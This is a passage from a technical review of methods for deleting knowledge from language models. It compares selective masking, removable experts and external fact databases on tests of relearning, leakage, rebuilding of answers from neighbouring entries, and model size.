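| Test text | Masking and deletion | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
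| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Subjects close to biology | 38% | 7% | 67% |

A loss of 5% on general subjects is small, but the loss on nearby subjects is large. The filtered models did better on general subjects because they were trained with the same amount of computation, with other text replacing the missing articles. For a developer who never wants the biology, weak filtering therefore preserved more ability. A removable part is more useful to someone who wants both versions, such as one with biology for approved researchers and one without it for everyone else.

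That use requires the model to be good at biology before deletion, and the standard version wasn't. An ordinary model could have matched its biology loss with 85% less computation. The small reserved part may not have had room to store the subject well. So the masked model relearned as slowly as the filtered ones partly because it had never learned much biology.

A looser version gave biology four times as many hidden units and let training on biology text update the word embeddings and some other shared parameters. Its biology penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards, compared with about 95% for filtering. This is much closer to a useful modular memory, but the relearning test used the standard version. Repeating the test on the looser version would show whether a subject that a network has stored properly can still be deleted completely.

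Neither version can handle unforeseen requests, because the developer has to choose the subject before training. The study got similar results for articles on warfare, but only by training another set of models. It also describes a method that adds new neurons to a finished model and moves unwanted knowledge into them before deleting them. That would suit requests made after training better, though the method must then extract the knowledge from parameters that already encode it.

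The only evidence on the size test comes from *Beyond Data Filtering*, which found that leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This eightfold range is slightly short of tenfold. The trend is encouraging because the reserved part stayed the same size while the rest of the network grew.

Leakage can fall while the total amount of Spanish leaked stays the same or rises. The largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so at the same rate of missing labels, leakage would have to fall about eightfold to keep the total constant. The study cites evidence that the number of harmful examples needed to influence a model stays about the same as models grow. If that also holds for unwanted knowledge, the total is the better measure of risk. Masking would still leak far less than filtering, which lets all the missed text through.

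### Keeping facts in a database

Storing facts in a database outside the network avoids having to reserve parameters for each subject. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, train models to look up specific facts instead of memorising them. Later work calls these limited memory language models.

Each database entry links an entity and a relation to a value, for example Napoleon and "birth date" to 15 August 1769. To build the database, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents and trained a smaller model to do the same for about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million entries. The training text contains a lookup request before each marked fact, followed by the value the database returns.

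The model trains on the request and the surrounding text, but the prediction loss excludes the returned value. The model therefore learns when to make a request, what to request and how to use the returned value, but it isn't directly trained to produce that value. In use, when the model writes a request, the program pauses generation, finds the closest matching entry and inserts its value into the text. Deleting a fact means deleting its entries, with no change to the model's parameters.

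Zhao and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-1B and deleted the entries for 5% of TOFU's invented authors. The benchmark's statistical test found no significant difference between the result and a model that had never learned about those authors. The other scores didn't fall, whereas NPO damaged what the model was meant to keep. Among the designs described here, this is the closest published match to a control, although a test on 200 questions can miss a small difference. Nobody then fine-tuned the model to see how quickly it relearned the deleted facts.

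Deletion from the database can only work if the parameters don't hold a second copy. Zhao and colleagues checked this by switching the database off in a model with 382 million parameters. The first score below is the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. The second is the share of short statements for which the missing word was among the model's first five:

| Model | Biographies | Missing words |
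|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Lookup model, database on | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Lookup model, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

The large drops show how much the model relies on its database, but not that its parameters lack the facts. Without the database, the lookup model wrote biographies almost as accurately as the ordinary model, which never had one. Both scores are low and may mostly reflect safe guesses. The lookup model scored 13.5 points below the ordinary model on the missing-word test, which is better evidence that it memorised less. Even on that test, a model can guess "actor" after "is an Indian" without knowing the person. Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the parameters.

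The lookup models performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size on five tests of language understanding. Whether they pass the ability test depends on which computation is counted. By the usual rules of thumb, training the 382-million-parameter model took about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Reading the Wikipedia text with the eight-billion-parameter annotating model would alone take about 5 × 10¹⁹ more. Developers can reuse the annotated text for many models, so this extra computation matters less for a large family of models than for one small model. Lookup requests also lengthen the text the model must process.

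The models in this study range from 124 to 382 million parameters, about a threefold difference. Lookup raised the biography score by 9.9 points in the smaller GPT-2 model and 9.5 in the larger one, and by 20.5 points in the smaller Llama-style model and 17.9 in the larger one. The gain depended much more on the network's design than on its size. These figures measure accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues tested deletion at only one size.

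### Answers that return from neighbouring entries

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) examined deletion from such a database in more detail. They used the 382-million-parameter model with its published database and with twelve small databases they built, covering countries, politicians and sports. For each fact, they removed its entry and any others that stated the same fact under different names. They then asked the model about the fact in six ways, with lookup switched on and off.

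Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer with lookup off only 0.11% of the time, or about 13 times. With lookup on, answers returned much more often, depending on what else was in the database. The last column divides the score after deletion by the score before it:

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published database | 46% | 0.7% | 2% |
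| One clean entry per fact | 33% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Entries under other names | 33% | 6.2% | 19% |
| Similar facts with different answers | 46% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Reworded facts with the same answer | 33% | 13.6% | 41% |

The last row shows how the system can rebuild a fact. Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The deletion procedure missed another entry, which gave it as the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States", because the names didn't match. The lookup then found that entry and returned the deleted answer. The overall rate of 13.6% looks low partly because the model had answered only a third of these questions correctly before deletion.

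Some of this may depend on one setting. The lookup normally requires a minimum similarity between the request and an entry, but in this audit it returned the closest entry if none met the minimum. A system that returned nothing instead might rebuild fewer facts. It would probably also fail more often on facts that are still in the database but worded unexpectedly.

Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every entry that is similar enough to the target, or storing alternative wordings as pointers to a single record. The first option could remove facts that someone wants to keep, much as deleting supporting facts from a network can damage its other knowledge. With a database, the developer can at least see which entries will be deleted. Neither option deals with answers that require combining several facts, and the audit didn't test such answers.

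The kind of prompt made little difference once the entry was deleted. Across the six kinds, average word overlap with the correct answer ranged from 17% to 57% before deletion but only from 7% to 10% afterwards. This is a better result than Shah and colleagues got from ordinary unlearned models, whose recall of Harry Potter facts rose by about 16 points when a question seemed to come from an official.

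The result with lookup off is weaker evidence than it seems. Raeesi and Roed adjusted the model's output to make it request lookups reliably, and with lookup off, those requests returned "unknown". A model trained to use whatever the database returns may then fail to answer even if its parameters contain the fact. This may help explain why the model almost never gave a deleted answer here but completed 38.5% of statements in the earlier test with its database off. Removing the lookup option, or fine-tuning the model to answer directly, would be a harder test of its parameters.

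A database works well for many unforeseen requests, because the developer can delete any entry at any time. But it covers only what the annotating model recognised as a fact and could express as an entity, a relation and a value. Deleting entries is therefore better suited to privacy requests than to removing dangerous skills, since someone's address fits this format but an understanding of virology does not.

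### Larger stores and trainable memory

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026), a successor to this design, can store a wider range of facts. It replaces the fixed relations with pieces of text and the written requests with vectors. When the model reaches a fact, it produces a special token. The program uses the model's hidden representation at that token to find the entry with the closest vector, and inserts that entry's text. As in the earlier design, training leaves the fact itself out of the prediction loss.

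This produced 240 million entries from Wikipedia, compared with 145 million when Feldman and colleagues applied the older method to the same text. A larger version that also covers general web pages has 2.2 billion entries. At both 135 million and 360 million parameters, the models predicted text better than ordinary models trained on the same data. The 360-million-parameter model also did about as well as GPT-4o mini on a test of factual questions.

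Each entry records its source document, so a developer could remove everything that came from a withdrawn book. Removing everything about one person is harder. An entry may contain only a date or a place, with the person's identity implicit in its vector, and a fact that appears in a hundred documents may have a hundred entries. The reworded facts in the audit by Raeesi and Roed suggest that missing even one of these entries could restore the answer.

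Trainable memory layers look similar but store knowledge inside the network. Each layer contains a large table of vectors, and the model selects the few rows that best match its current representation and adds their contents to it. Training fills the table, so a row needn't correspond to any particular fact, and a fact may be spread across several rows that also serve other facts. Feldman and colleagues present these layers as a way to increase a model's capacity and factual accuracy, and note that their contents are "not directly inspectable or editable". The layers weren't designed for deletion, and the name "memory" is no reason to expect them to pass these tests.

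### Results so far

The table compares the four designs with deletion results. The experts column covers the version that Cloud and colleagues tested, and the last column covers the original database design by Zhao and colleagues.

| Test | Gradient routing | Selective masking | Removable experts | Fact database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Loss only | Loss only | Loss only | Matched control on TOFU; some answers returned in the audit |
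| Relearning | No, when all labels were present | Yes at 254M, but little biology stored | No | Not tested |
| General ability | No | Close on general subjects, worse on nearby ones | Checked only on stories | Similar at equal model size; annotation costs extra |
| Rebuilding | Tested only on digit images | Not tested | Not tested | No; neighbouring entries restored answers |
| Unforeseen requests | No | No | No | Yes, for facts with their own entries |
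| Tenfold size range | No comparable results across sizes | Leakage only, over an eightfold range | One size only | Not tested |
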